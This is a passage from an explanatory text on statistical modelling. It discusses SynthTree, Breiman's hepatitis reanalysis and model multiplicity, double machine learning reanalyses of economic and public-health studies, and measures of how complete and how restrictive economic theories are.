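A hybrid still needs its black box for every case that its rules don't cover. *SynthTree* (Kuriabov and Li, 2024) uses the black box only during training. The final model is a decision tree with a separate linear equation in each end group, or leaf. Small leaves contain too few cases to fit a stable equation, so the black box supplies additional cases, which Kuriabov and Li call co-supervision.

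1. Fit one or more black boxes to the training data, and sort the cases into tens or hundreds of small clusters of similar cases.
2. In each cluster, simulate 100 new cases from a normal distribution with the cluster's averages and variances. Let the black box that is most accurate in that cluster supply their responses.
3. Fit a sparse linear equation to the real and simulated cases of each cluster.
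4. Build a tree that splits the clusters by thresholds on single variables, so that clusters with similar equations stay together. The distance between two equations is the average squared difference between their predictions over the cases of both clusters.
5. Fit one linear equation per leaf, again using real and simulated cases, and choose the size of the tree by cross-validation.

Kuriabov and Li tested SynthTree on eight data sets and averaged the results over five random splits into training and test data. The table shows results for the version that draws on four black boxes. The first four rows give AUROC, where higher is better, and the last four give the typical prediction error, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of the gap between the plain regression and the best black box that SynthTree closed.

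| Data set | Plain regression | SynthTree | Best black box | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with skin cancer | 0.738 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 62% |
| Road accidents (driver's sex) | 0.715 | 0.763 | 0.886 | 28% |
| Reoffending | 0.680 | 0.743 | 0.843 | 39% |
| Sales upgrades | 0.738 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 98% |
| California house values | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.496 | 7% |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 | 89% |
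| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 2.387 | 2.137 | 2.121 | 94% |
| Response time of a servo motor | 0.876 | 0.533 | 0.365 | 67% |

SynthTree beat plain regression on every benchmark, but the gain ranged from very large to almost none. Its trees were also much smaller than ordinary decision trees, with 8 leaves against 15,823 on the house-value data. A pruned tree would have been a fairer comparison, because the ordinary tree came close to giving each of the 20,640 districts its own leaf.

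The simulated cases are a weak point. Within each cluster, the simulation treats the variables as unrelated, so it can produce combinations that don't occur, and the black box then has to extrapolate. This may have happened with the house values when a neural network was the only black box. The network's error was 0.590, but the SynthTree trained with it had an error of 1.566, twice that of plain regression. Simulated cases also add no new information about the world, so a confidence interval that counts them as observations will be too narrow.

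In Kuriabov and Li's skin cancer tree, the coefficients for age and sex were negative in all four leaves, while those for radiation treatment and an earlier cancer changed sign between leaves. The sign changes could mean that these variables matter differently for different patients, but there were only 388 patients and 73 columns of data, and doctors choose who receives radiation. Kuriabov and Li caution that models with about the same accuracy can have very different parameters, a problem known as model multiplicity. They suggest building trees with different black boxes and checking whether the leaves and coefficients agree.

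## Reanalyses of existing data with a flexible predictor

Scientists may draw the same conclusions from a regression and a flexible predictor even when the predictor has a lower test error. To check whether they do, a researcher can fit a flexible predictor to data that someone has already interpreted, usually with a regression, and see whether the interpretation still holds.

The best-known example comes from *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001). Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians started by assuming an equation for the data, while the other 2% treated the process that produced the data as unknown and judged a fitted function by its predictions. He sided with the 2%, claiming that a more accurate model also gives "more reliable information" about how nature relates X to Y.

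Breiman argued that a regression's conclusions describe the equation, and describe the world only if the equation resembles the process that produced the data. The usual checks often miss a poor equation. He simulated data with seven explanatory variables and made the relationship gradually more curved, and standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Unlike these tests, test error is not limited by the number of variables, so he proposed it as the measure of how well a model imitates nature.

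Inferring the mechanism from predictive accuracy is less secure. With data from only a few wheat fields, an equation that wrongly ignores magnesium can predict better than the true one. Breiman supported the inference with examples, and he worked out the one about hepatitis most fully.

### The hepatitis patients

The data cover 155 patients, of whom 32 died, and 19 explanatory variables. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then ran a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the patients. None of Gregory's four variables was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, and Diaconis and Efron warned against taking his list too seriously.

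Breiman fitted logistic regressions and random forests to the same patients. He estimated each model's error by leaving out a random tenth of the patients, fitting the model to the rest, and averaging the error on the left-out patients over 100 repetitions.

| Model | Variables used | Error | Equivalent number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone a survivor | none | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
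| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

Researchers often rank the variables in a logistic regression by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest on this measure, but a regression with only those two did worse than predicting that everyone survived. The forest's permutation importance was highest for variables 12 and 17, which the public data file lists as fluid in the abdomen and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. The two are highly correlated, and a forest with both did no better than a forest with only one of them.

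Breiman slightly overstated the result when he concluded that one variable, either 12 or 17, provides virtually all of the predictive capability. The full forest beats the baseline by 8.3 percentage points, and a single variable accounts for 6.3 of them.

He took the example as proof that a weak predictor can't identify the important variables and a strong one can. He also reports that logistic regression had an error of 15.7% with variable 12 alone, against 17.4% with all 19 variables, but he uses this only as a partial check on the forest. The result seems at least as useful, because the forest's importance scores led him to a simple model that a doctor can easily read and that closed a third of the gap in error between the full logistic regression and the forest.

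These differences come from very few patients, though. The forest classified about eight more patients correctly than the full regression did, and the one-variable regression about three more. Repeating the split 100 times makes the estimates steadier but adds no patients. If the forest was right about 14 patients whom the regression got wrong, and wrong about 6 whom the regression got right, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.12. The 15.7% error is also probably a little too low, since Breiman seems to have picked variable 12 using all the patients, including those he then used to measure the error.

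### Model multiplicity

A researcher who fitted a forest to variable 12 would report that survival depends on fluid in the abdomen, while a colleague who used variable 17 would report that it depends on albumin, and the two forests would have the same error rate. Breiman called this model multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident.

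Multiplicity may explain some of the instability that Diaconis and Efron found. Variables 12 and 17 each add little to an equation that already includes the other, so a selection procedure tends to keep whichever does slightly better in a given resample. Breiman found 12 or 17 in seven of the ten resamples for which Diaconis and Efron had listed the selected variables. Efron replied with a fuller count, in which one or the other appeared in 60% of the resamples and variable 19 alone appeared in 59%. The two variables do seem to share a signal, but the resamples don't show that this signal matters more than variable 19.

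It is unclear what "important" should mean in such a case. Richard Olshen, who wrote a book on decision trees with Breiman, distinguishes three senses in *Remembering Leo Breiman*. He counts a variable as important if it predicts the response by itself, or if the other variables predict worse without it. He also counts a variable that can be roughly predicted from a set of others, and vice versa, when the set as a whole is important. Variables 12 and 17 fit this third sense well. A careful analyst would report that a failing liver shows up in both measurements, and that 155 patients are too few to tell which of them carries the information.

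Many different models can predict about equally well even when no two variables are obvious substitutes for each other. With 30 explanatory variables, there are 142,506 possible five-variable regressions, and many usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as examples. Only one variable, x₈, appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Black boxes are no more stable. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

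Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a commercial case in his comment on the essay. He fitted logistic regressions to predict which customers would repay, using between 27 and 36 customer characteristics, and all of them performed equally well on test data. He kept the smallest, which had 162 coefficients, only one of them statistically significant. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Hoadley doubted that anyone can measure a variable's importance. He expected that for any variable that matters in one accurate model, an analyst could build an equally accurate model from other inputs without it.

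Averaging helps with the instability. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which the researchers repeatedly selected the best 4 of 15 variables on different resamples and averaged the resulting logistic regressions. The average was significantly more accurate and more stable than a single four-variable regression. But it is no longer a four-variable equation, so some simplicity is lost.

### Objections and a reassessment after twenty years

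In one of the comments published with the essay, David Cox, whose regression model for survival times is standard in medicine, disagreed with its main thrust. He preferred to start from a scientific question, whereas Breiman started from data. He accepted that a black box may be best for predicting under conditions like those in the data, as in flood forecasting. But many predictions are about conditions that the data don't cover, and these require some understanding of the process. One example is estimating how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. He also suspected that poor data and study design weaken conclusions more often than a poor choice of model does.

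Breiman agreed about predictions under new conditions, and thought it reasonable to make them with a simple model combined with subject knowledge. He was less impressed by how Cox's school checks its models. In a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth, he found a regression on 68 diabetes patients with an R² of 0.34, which the book describes as reasonably large for the field. He found no estimate of its test error.

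Efron objected that it is hard to compare methods honestly because researchers easily pick favourable examples or put more effort into the new method than the old one. He also wrote that complicated methods are harder to criticise, and that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is satisfied if a machine reads addresses correctly, but Gregory also wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis. Breiman replied that nobody should trust a model to identify causes if it barely beats a baseline such as predicting that everyone survives, and that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it ranks highly. He admitted that variable importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

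The first half of that reply has held up better than the second. A test error close to the baseline is a good reason to distrust a regression's coefficients, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good description. In Apley's simulations, networks that predicted almost perfectly often had useless partial dependence curves.

Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, reach a similar conclusion. They accept "Breiman won" as a rough summary of how statistical practice has changed. Papers in statistics journals now commonly report test errors, and students who read Breiman's essay wonder why it was controversial. But they think later work on random forests has shown the limits of putting prediction first, and three of their points are relevant to the hepatitis data.

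Shuffling a variable, as Breiman did, tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, and variables 12 and 17 are correlated. His importance scores are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The forests and regressions he fitted to one variable at a time are better evidence for the finding, because they don't involve shuffling. Refitting the forest without one of the two variables, as Hooker and Mentch prefer, would probably make each look unimportant, because the other would still be in the forest.

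They also report that forests have their largest advantage when the data are noisy. The random choice of variables at each split works like regularisation. Similar randomness also makes linear models more accurate, often more accurate than lasso. The forest may therefore have predicted better than the regression on the hepatitis data without finding any curve or interaction. Breiman's plots show the predicted probability of death changing almost linearly with each of the two variables, and a plain regression with 19 variables and only 32 deaths will have a high variance. He did not try a regularised regression, which would have been a fairer comparison.

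Their most surprising result is that adding columns of pure noise to the data can make forests more accurate. A test will then correctly show that those columns improve accuracy, although they have no connection with the response. Hooker and Mentch conclude that a variable's contribution to accuracy can be a property of the algorithm rather than of the world. They suggest asking whether an unrelated variable, such as the current level of the microwave background radiation, would have been just as useful.

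They also describe a project in which the two cultures worked well together. It studied whether temperature affects the autumn migration of tree swallows, using 25,727 records by amateur birdwatchers from six wildlife refuges on the north-eastern coast of the United States. Temperature follows the calendar so closely that it adds little to a prediction that already uses the date, and shuffling it would create hot days in December. The researchers replaced it with the difference between each day's temperature and the average for that day and place, much like the residuals in double machine learning. They then fitted one set of decision trees to these data and another to a copy with the differences shuffled, and tested whether the two sets made different predictions at 25 times and places in each refuge. The evidence for an effect was strong in four refuges and much weaker in the northernmost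 and southernmost ones, where the researchers had expected temperature to matter less.

### Published studies reanalysed with double machine learning

With double machine learning, which uses predictors to remove the influence of control variables, economists can repeat a published analysis with the same controls but without assuming that their effects are linear.

A good test case is the long-running question of whether Americans' saving in 401(k) plans, which employers offer, replaces saving in individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people open themselves. People who join a 401(k) plan are probably keener savers than those who don't. In a 2003 study, Alberto Abadie therefore used eligibility for a plan as an instrument, a variable that affects participation but should affect IRA saving only through participation. Employers don't decide who is eligible at random, so he controlled for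 family income, age, age squared, marital status and family size.

Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, reanalysed his data on 9,275 people. They computed the standard estimate, which is an average of effects that gives extra weight to groups in which about half of the people are eligible. They also estimated the plain average effect on compliers, who join a plan if they are eligible and not otherwise. The table gives the effect of joining a 401(k) plan on the chance of having an IRA, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

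| How the controls enter | Standard estimate | Average effect on compliers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original study | 2.74 (1.32) | 1.65 (1.35) |
| With more terms, chosen by hand | 1.67 (1.32) | 1.77 (1.28) |
| Double machine learning, range over six algorithms | 1.65 to 2.87 | 1.61 to 3.66 |
| Double machine learning, algorithms combined by stacking | 2.00 (1.32) | 2.15 (1.28) |

The original estimate was statistically significant and suggested that 401(k) plans also encourage people to open IRAs. The standard estimate has a causal interpretation only if the probability of being eligible is a linear function of the controls, and a test for curvature clearly rejected this assumption. Słoczyński and colleagues then added powers of income and age up to the fifth and a separate term for each family size, without using a black-box predictor. The test no longer rejected the assumption, and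 the estimate fell by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant.

Double machine learning gave broadly similar answers, but they varied with the algorithm. The standard estimates ranged from 1.65 to 1.94 with the three regularised regressions and from 2.15 to 2.87 with the three tree-based methods. One of the six standard estimates and two of the six estimates for compliers were significant at the 5% level. A researcher who ran only one algorithm could therefore have reported a significant or a non-significant effect without making a mistake. Słoczyński and colleagues recommend reporting at least two or three algorithms, or stacking them.

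The conclusion that 401(k) saving did not replace IRA saving on a large scale holds in every version. Such replacement would make the effect strongly negative, but none of the 95% intervals extends below −1.3 points.

Some other choices also change the estimates in studies of this kind more than the choice of algorithm does. The same guide revisits a study of bail in which the instrument was whether a defendant came before the most lenient judge. The standard estimate was that detention before trial lengthens a sentence by 666 days, but this estimate is not valid if the judge who is most lenient overall is harsher with some groups of defendants. An approach that allows for such groups and corrects for using many instruments, without any flexible predictor, reduces the estimate to 51–56 days, which is not significantly different from zero.

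*Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (Baiardi, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses three influential studies of immigration. All three use shift-share instruments, which typically combine where earlier immigrants settled with how many immigrants arrive nationally to predict how many a place receives. Places that attracted immigrants in the past differ from other places in many ways, so these instruments need a rich set of controls.

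The results were mixed:

- In a 2020 study of American cities in the early twentieth century, flexible adjustment made the instrument a stronger predictor of immigration. The political effect in the original baseline analysis broadly held up, but the economic effect disappeared. When Baiardi and colleagues added further controls, both effects disappeared, with the conventional method as well as with double machine learning.
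- In two studies of voters' and parties' attitudes, from 2019 and 2022, flexible adjustment left the instruments weak. Too little of their variation remained to estimate an effect of immigration with any confidence.

The loss of instrument strength in the attitude studies is another case of the small-residuals problem. A linear adjustment leaves more variation in the instrument, which can make the instrument look strong when part of that variation is nonlinear confounding that the adjustment missed. But a flexible predictor may also remove valid variation. In simulations calibrated to these studies, Baiardi and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than the conventional one when the instrument was strong and the confounding nonlinear, and that its inference was more reliable when the instrument was weak.

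Across the 401(k) study and the three immigration studies, one main result held up in its baseline form, and the others weakened, vanished or became too uncertain to interpret. These results can't be used to estimate how often published findings would fail, because the researchers chose the studies to demonstrate problems with instruments and controls, and four economics studies are a small sample.

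The choice of algorithm mattered far more in an analysis of public health data. After their simulations, Xu and colleagues estimated how rurality affects obesity in 2,999 American counties. They measured rurality in 2013, on an official scale from 1 to 9, and obesity in 2021. They controlled for income, age, education, race, health insurance and other characteristics. The table gives the effect on the percentage of adults with obesity, with 95% intervals.

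| Method that predicts obesity and rurality | One step on the scale | Non-metropolitan instead of metropolitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) |
| Random forest | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.64) |
| Neural network | 0.36 (0.30 to 0.42) | 1.29 (0.94 to 1.64) |

Linear regression estimates that going from the most urban to the most rural counties, a change of eight steps, adds about half a percentage point of obesity, while the network estimates nearly three. All three methods give a positive effect, but a health department would treat half a point and three points very differently. Xu and colleagues can't say whether the network captured a complex pattern or overestimated the effect, though in their simulations it tended to underestimate.

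### What a reanalysis can show when nobody knows the truth

The two obesity intervals are for the same coefficient, but the one from linear regression ends at 0.11 and the one from the network begins at 0.30, so at least one of them misses it. When reasonable algorithms disagree by more than their standard errors, the published uncertainty is too small, whichever algorithm is right.

Comparing test errors can show that an algorithm is doing badly, but not that the best one is good enough. Simulations built to resemble the data can help with this, as long as the simulated truth resembles the real one.

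Agreement between methods doesn't rule out missing controls either. In the study of American cities, the conventional method and double machine learning both showed a political effect, but neither did after Baiardi and colleagues added more controls.

Using several algorithms also gives researchers more opportunities to choose a result they like. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, thinks that people abuse machine learning as much as they abuse linear regression, and that Breiman was wrong to expect predictive methods to solve the problem. His example of good practice is a 1964 study by Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, who used word counts to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 disputed *Federalist* papers. They checked whether the result depended on a few words, whether problems with the data could explain it, and whether simpler methods gave the same answer.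 They found each time that Madison was the author. A reanalysis with a flexible predictor is another such check, and it is most useful when the researcher says beforehand what result would count against the original conclusion.

Kass also objects to relying on test error because cross-validation assumes that the cases left out are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. That may be true for a business predicting how next month's customers will behave, but he finds it a "staggeringly strange" assumption for most of science, where results need to hold across different experiments, instruments and even species. The error rates for the hepatitis patients all come from the same 155 people, so they don't measure how well any of the models would do in another hospital.

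### How far science has moved from inference to prediction

Breiman guessed that 2% of statisticians belonged to the algorithmic culture. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, tried to measure the change across all of science. They searched for 255 techniques in the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 and found 4.9 million publications that mention at least one. They classified linear and logistic regression as techniques for inference, and neural networks and combinations of many models, such as boosting, as techniques for prediction.

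Logistic regression is the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of these publications. Linear regression and neural networks each appear in 7%, and deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, in 4%. But use is shifting towards prediction. Deep learning has grown quickly in every domain since about 2015, while the two regressions have made up a shrinking share of the 4.9 million publications since 2016. Since 2022, large language models have grown fastest, and researchers using them usually control only the prompt and cannot access the training data or the weights.

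Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive methods are displacing inferential ones in health and social science, where results used to have to be interpretable to be accepted. Their evidence is stronger for medicine than for social science. From the period up to 2015 to the years since, the share of regressions fell markedly in medicine but stayed stable or rose slightly in the social sciences, economics and business. The yearly figures, however, show a decline in the social sciences too.

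One of their measures also understates the growth of the regressions. It divides the growth of a technique's share of the machine learning literature by the growth of the field's total output. Suppose that machine learning papers increase by 20% a year, the field as a whole grows by 5%, and logistic regression keeps a constant share of the machine learning papers. The number of papers that use logistic regression then grows four times as fast as the field, but the measure is 0.95, which Méndez Isla and colleagues would read as slower growth than the field's.

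Keyword counts also miss the many regressions that abstracts don't mention, and you can't tell from a method's name whether the authors used it to predict or to explain. For the yearly trends, Méndez Isla and colleagues divide each publication equally among the techniques it mentions. A paper whose abstract mentions only logistic regression counts as one publication for regression, but one that also mentions a random forest counts as half. If more scientists started using the two together, regression would appear to decline in these figures.

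## Laboratory data: how much of the predictable variation a theory captures

Breiman compared the errors of his hepatitis models with the error of predicting that every patient survives. This comparison shows how much a model improves on a crude guess, but not how much more improvement is possible. Part of any test error comes from influences that the explanatory variables don't include, and no model that uses the same variables can remove it. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) note in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* that an accuracy of 55% is excellent for predicting from past prices whether a share will rise, but very poor for predicting a planet's movement from the masses and positions of the bodies around it.

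The irreducible error is the test error of the best possible prediction rule for a given set of explanatory variables. For squared error, it is the noise term σ² in the bias-variance formula. Measuring an additional variable can lower it.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2022, turn this idea into a score for theories:

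completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_irreducible)

Each E is a test error. The researcher chooses the naive rule, which is a crude prediction such as guessing at random. Completeness is 0% for a theory that does no better than the naive rule and 100% for one that leaves only the irreducible error.

An example with their numbers shows why the denominator matters. A bank makes four kinds of loan offer equally often. An offer can have a low interest rate, a short term, both or neither. A theory holds that each attraction raises the chance of acceptance by the same amount β. Suppose that customers in two towns behave as follows:

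| Offer | Acceptance in town A | Acceptance in town B | Fitted theory, both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attraction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short term only | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Low rate only | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In both towns, the best β is 0.5 and the theory's mean squared error is 0.125. The irreducible error in town A is also 0.125, because nobody can predict which half of the customers will accept an offer with one attraction. In town B it is only 0.045. If the naive rule predicts 50% for everyone, its error is 0.25, and the theory's completeness is 0.125/0.125 = 100% in town A and 0.125/0.205 = 61% in town B. A researcher in town B should look for a better formula that gives the interest rate more weight than the term.

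When the error measure is squared error and the naive rule always predicts the average response, completeness is the theory's R² divided by the highest R² that any model could reach. Completeness is 0.50/0.50 = 1 in town A and 0.50/0.82 ≈ 0.61 in town B. A theory can therefore be complete even if its R² is low.

### Estimating the irreducible error

In a real study nobody knows the true acceptance rates, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table. For each distinct combination of the explanatory variables, the table stores the average response in the training data, or the most common response when the response is a choice between actions. The stored value is the prediction for left-out cases with the same combination. Because the table does not restrict the form of the relationship, its test error comes close to the irreducible error when there are enough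 cases per combination.

The method suits laboratory experiments, where researchers can ask many people the same few questions. Fudenberg and colleagues averaged between 50 and 179 responses per combination. The method would fail on the Portuguese school records, because hardly any two pupils share all their attributes, so most rows of the table would contain one pupil.

In such cases a black-box predictor has to replace the table. Its accuracy is only a lower bound on the achievable accuracy, because it may not capture all the predictable variation. If it doesn't, the theory's completeness comes out too high. In one of the applications below, averaged decision trees had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the lookup table. Measured against the trees, the theory's completeness would have been about 81% instead of 68%.

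### Three applications

Fudenberg and colleagues computed completeness for leading theories in three areas of experimental economics. All errors are cross-validated.

| What the theory predicts | Naive rule | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value people put on a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| First move in a game, set A | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in a game, set B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
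| First move in a game, set C | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Next flip in a made-up coin sequence | 0.2500 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

**Lotteries.** The data are 8,906 valuations by 179 students in Zurich of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each. A valuation, or certainty equivalent, is the smallest sure payment that the student would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout. The theory is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, it predicts

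v⁻¹( w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂) )

The function v converts money into subjective value, for gains as v(z) = z^α, and v⁻¹ converts it back. The function w distorts the odds:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If α = δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, then w(0.1) is 0.25 and w(0.9) is 0.75. The student then values a 10% chance of 100 francs at 25 francs and a 90% chance at only 75.

The theory's mean squared error is 68.43, and the lookup table's is only slightly lower, because nearly all of the error comes from different students valuing the same lottery differently. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an earlier preprint by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), reports a slightly lower error of 67.38 and a completeness of 95%. Its formula lacks the conversion back into money, which probably explains the difference, so 92% is the better figure.

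**Games.** The game data contain 23,137 first moves in 486 games in which each of two players chooses among three actions. The theory, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that players reason to different depths. Some choose at random, some choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others reply to a mixture of these simpler players. In practice the model's prediction for these games is always the action with the highest average payoff against a random opponent. In one game the three actions pay

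- 40, 10 or 70, depending on the opponent's move (average 40);
- 20, 80 or 0 (average 33);
- 30, 100 or 60 (average 63).

The model predicts the third. Both players would earn 80 if both chose the second.

Set A contains the games in which no action is always worse than another. Set B contains games like the one above, where players could earn much more in total than they would by following the theory's reasoning. In set C, one action earns far more than the others against an opponent who plays at random. The theory's error is lower in set B than in set A, but only because people's moves in set B are easier to predict. The theory captures the same share of the predictable variation in both sets.

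**Coin sequences.** In the third application, 471 people recruited online wrote 21,975 sequences of eight coin flips, trying to make them look random. The task is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Two theories by Matthew Rabin, one with Dimitri Vayanos, hold that people expect luck to even out and so put too many reversals into their sequences. The better theory reduces the naive rule's error of 0.25 by only 0.0008, but even the lookup table reduces it by only 0.0059.

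The 2019 preprint gives this theory's completeness as 24% in its introduction but 14% in its results table. The later manuscript also reports 14%, and the 2017 paper found roughly 15%. The true figure may be lower, because the lookup table's averages were still a little noisy even with all the sequences. Its error fell from 0.2592 with a tenth of the sequences to 0.2458 with half and 0.2441 with all of them. With 128 possible openings and this many sequences, the noise adds about 0.0016 to the error. Subtracting it puts the irreducible error near 0.2425 and the theory's completeness near 11%.

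### New formulas or new variables

Fudenberg and colleagues advise researchers to look for a better formula when completeness is low and for new variables when it is high.

Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then fitted prospect theory to each group separately. The theory's error fell to 57.14 and the irreducible error to 55.45. Adding the student's group as a variable therefore improved the predictions by about ten points, several times more than the best possible formula could have without it. The comparison is rough because the grouped analysis used different test cases.

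For the coin sequences, the 2017 results suggest that the problem is the formula. Kleinberg and colleagues gave standard machine-learning algorithms features that earlier researchers had proposed, such as properties of the preceding flips, and the algorithms predicted almost as well as the lookup table. Researchers seem to know the right variables but not how to combine them. A table with only eight entries, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips, achieves 59% of the possible improvement.

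The better theory also makes a wrong prediction. Its formula implies that heads is at least as likely after three tails in a row as after tails, heads, tails, but people wrote heads 52% of the time after three tails and 60% of the time after tails, heads, tails. They seem to have been continuing an alternating pattern as well as avoiding long runs.

Low completeness doesn't guarantee that a better simple theory exists. The remaining structure may be too complicated for any short formula, or researchers may not have thought of the right one yet, and we can't tell which from the score.

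### How the score depends on the data

A theory's completeness depends on the variables and experiments used to measure it. The cognitive hierarchy model is 68% or 97% complete depending on the games, so a researcher could make it look good by choosing games with one obviously attractive action. Fudenberg and colleagues treat this variation as useful because it shows where a theory works and where it needs improvement.

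Adding variables can lower a theory's completeness even when the theory stays the same. By a rough calculation, the version of prospect theory that ignores the three groups of students is only about 73% complete if group membership counts as a measured variable.

Completeness also depends on which participants are included. Fudenberg and colleagues had excluded people who repeated any sequence more than five times. When they instead kept everyone but used only each person's first 25 sequences, completeness dropped from 14% to 5%. The theory's error barely changed, at 0.2491, but the lookup table's error fell to 0.2326, probably because people who repeat themselves are easy to predict.

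The choice of naive rule made less difference. For the lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues tried many versions of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risk, as the naive rule, and the completeness of prospect theory never fell below 89%. These checks don't show whether the fitted theory would hold for other people or other kinds of lottery, and a transfer test is needed to find out.

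### Restrictiveness: could the theory have fitted anything?

A lookup table is 100% complete even though it explains nothing. More generally, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is weak evidence that the theory is relevant. Prospect theory may do well on the lotteries because people distort odds in the way it describes, or because its formula is flexible enough to fit almost any answers.

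Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, distinguish these possibilities by fitting the theory to made-up data. For the lotteries the procedure is:

1. Draw a random average valuation for each lottery, somewhere between its two prizes.
2. Keep only data sets in which a lottery with better prizes or better odds always has a higher value. Prospect theory is known to require this, so the test measures what the theory rules out beyond it.
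3. Fit the theory to each made-up data set and record the remaining squared error.
4. Divide the average error over 1,000 data sets by the average error of the naive rule on the same data.

The result, called the theory's restrictiveness, is 0 if the theory can fit anything and 1 if it fits made-up data no better than the naive rule does. High completeness and high restrictiveness together are good evidence for a theory, because such a theory fits what people do and would not have fitted most other things they might have done.

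An older measure, by the economist Reinhard Selten, is the share of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. Suppose there are two situations, each with a response between 0 and 1. Under one theory, the response is higher in the second situation. Another theory divides the possible results into a fine chessboard and allows only the squares of one color. Each theory fits half of the possible data sets exactly, but the chessboard theory comes close to fitting the rest. Its restrictiveness is 0.02, against 0.30 for the first theory, which rules out results far from any it allows.

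Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied the measure to lotteries, games and a field study:

| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *25 lotteries over gains* | | | |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| *466 games* | | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 44% |
| Best reply to a random opponent, with errors | 1 | 0.97 | 73% |
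| Cognitive hierarchy, with errors | 2 | 0.97 | 73% |
| *Loan take-up in 43 Indian villages* | | | |
| Regression on one network measure | 1 | 0.98 | 26% |
| Regression on eight network measures | 8 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Model of how news spreads | 4 | 0.93 | 7% |

Prospect theory is flexible. Its average error on made-up valuations is only about a quarter of the naive rule's, so capturing 95% of the predictable variation for two-outcome lotteries is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, rules out more but fits people's actual valuations badly.

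In prospect theory, the parameter γ, which bends the probability curve, greatly improves completeness and makes the theory only slightly less restrictive. The parameter δ, which raises or lowers the whole curve, makes the theory much more flexible but hardly improves its fit to real behaviour.

Two-outcome lotteries are also a weak test. The same three-parameter formula has a restrictiveness of 0.57 on lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 on lotteries with six. *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk* (Fudenberg and Puri, 2021) compared theories on lotteries with varying numbers of outcomes. The best model combined prospect theory with a preference for lotteries with fewer outcomes, allowed for differences between people, and predicted nearly as well as machine learning.

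The theories of games have lower completeness but are far more restrictive, so the part of behaviour they capture is more impressive. These figures are for predicting the whole distribution of moves, not just the most likely one, so they differ from those for sets A to C. In this setting a one-parameter model does as well as a two-parameter one, which suggests that including several levels of reasoning adds almost nothing once the model allows for errors.

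In the villages, a lender told local leaders about small loans, and the models predict how many other households took one. A regression of take-up on the leaders' centrality in the village's social network has higher restrictiveness and higher completeness than the detailed model of how news spreads. Since every village is unique, completeness here is R² on the fitted villages. For a regression, restrictiveness depends only on the number of parameters, because each extra variable absorbs about 1/42 of the variation in made-up data. Going from two network measures to eight raised R² from 0.34 to 0.36, whereas adding six columns of random numbers would have raised it by about 0.10 on average.

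### Scoring a theory before fitting it

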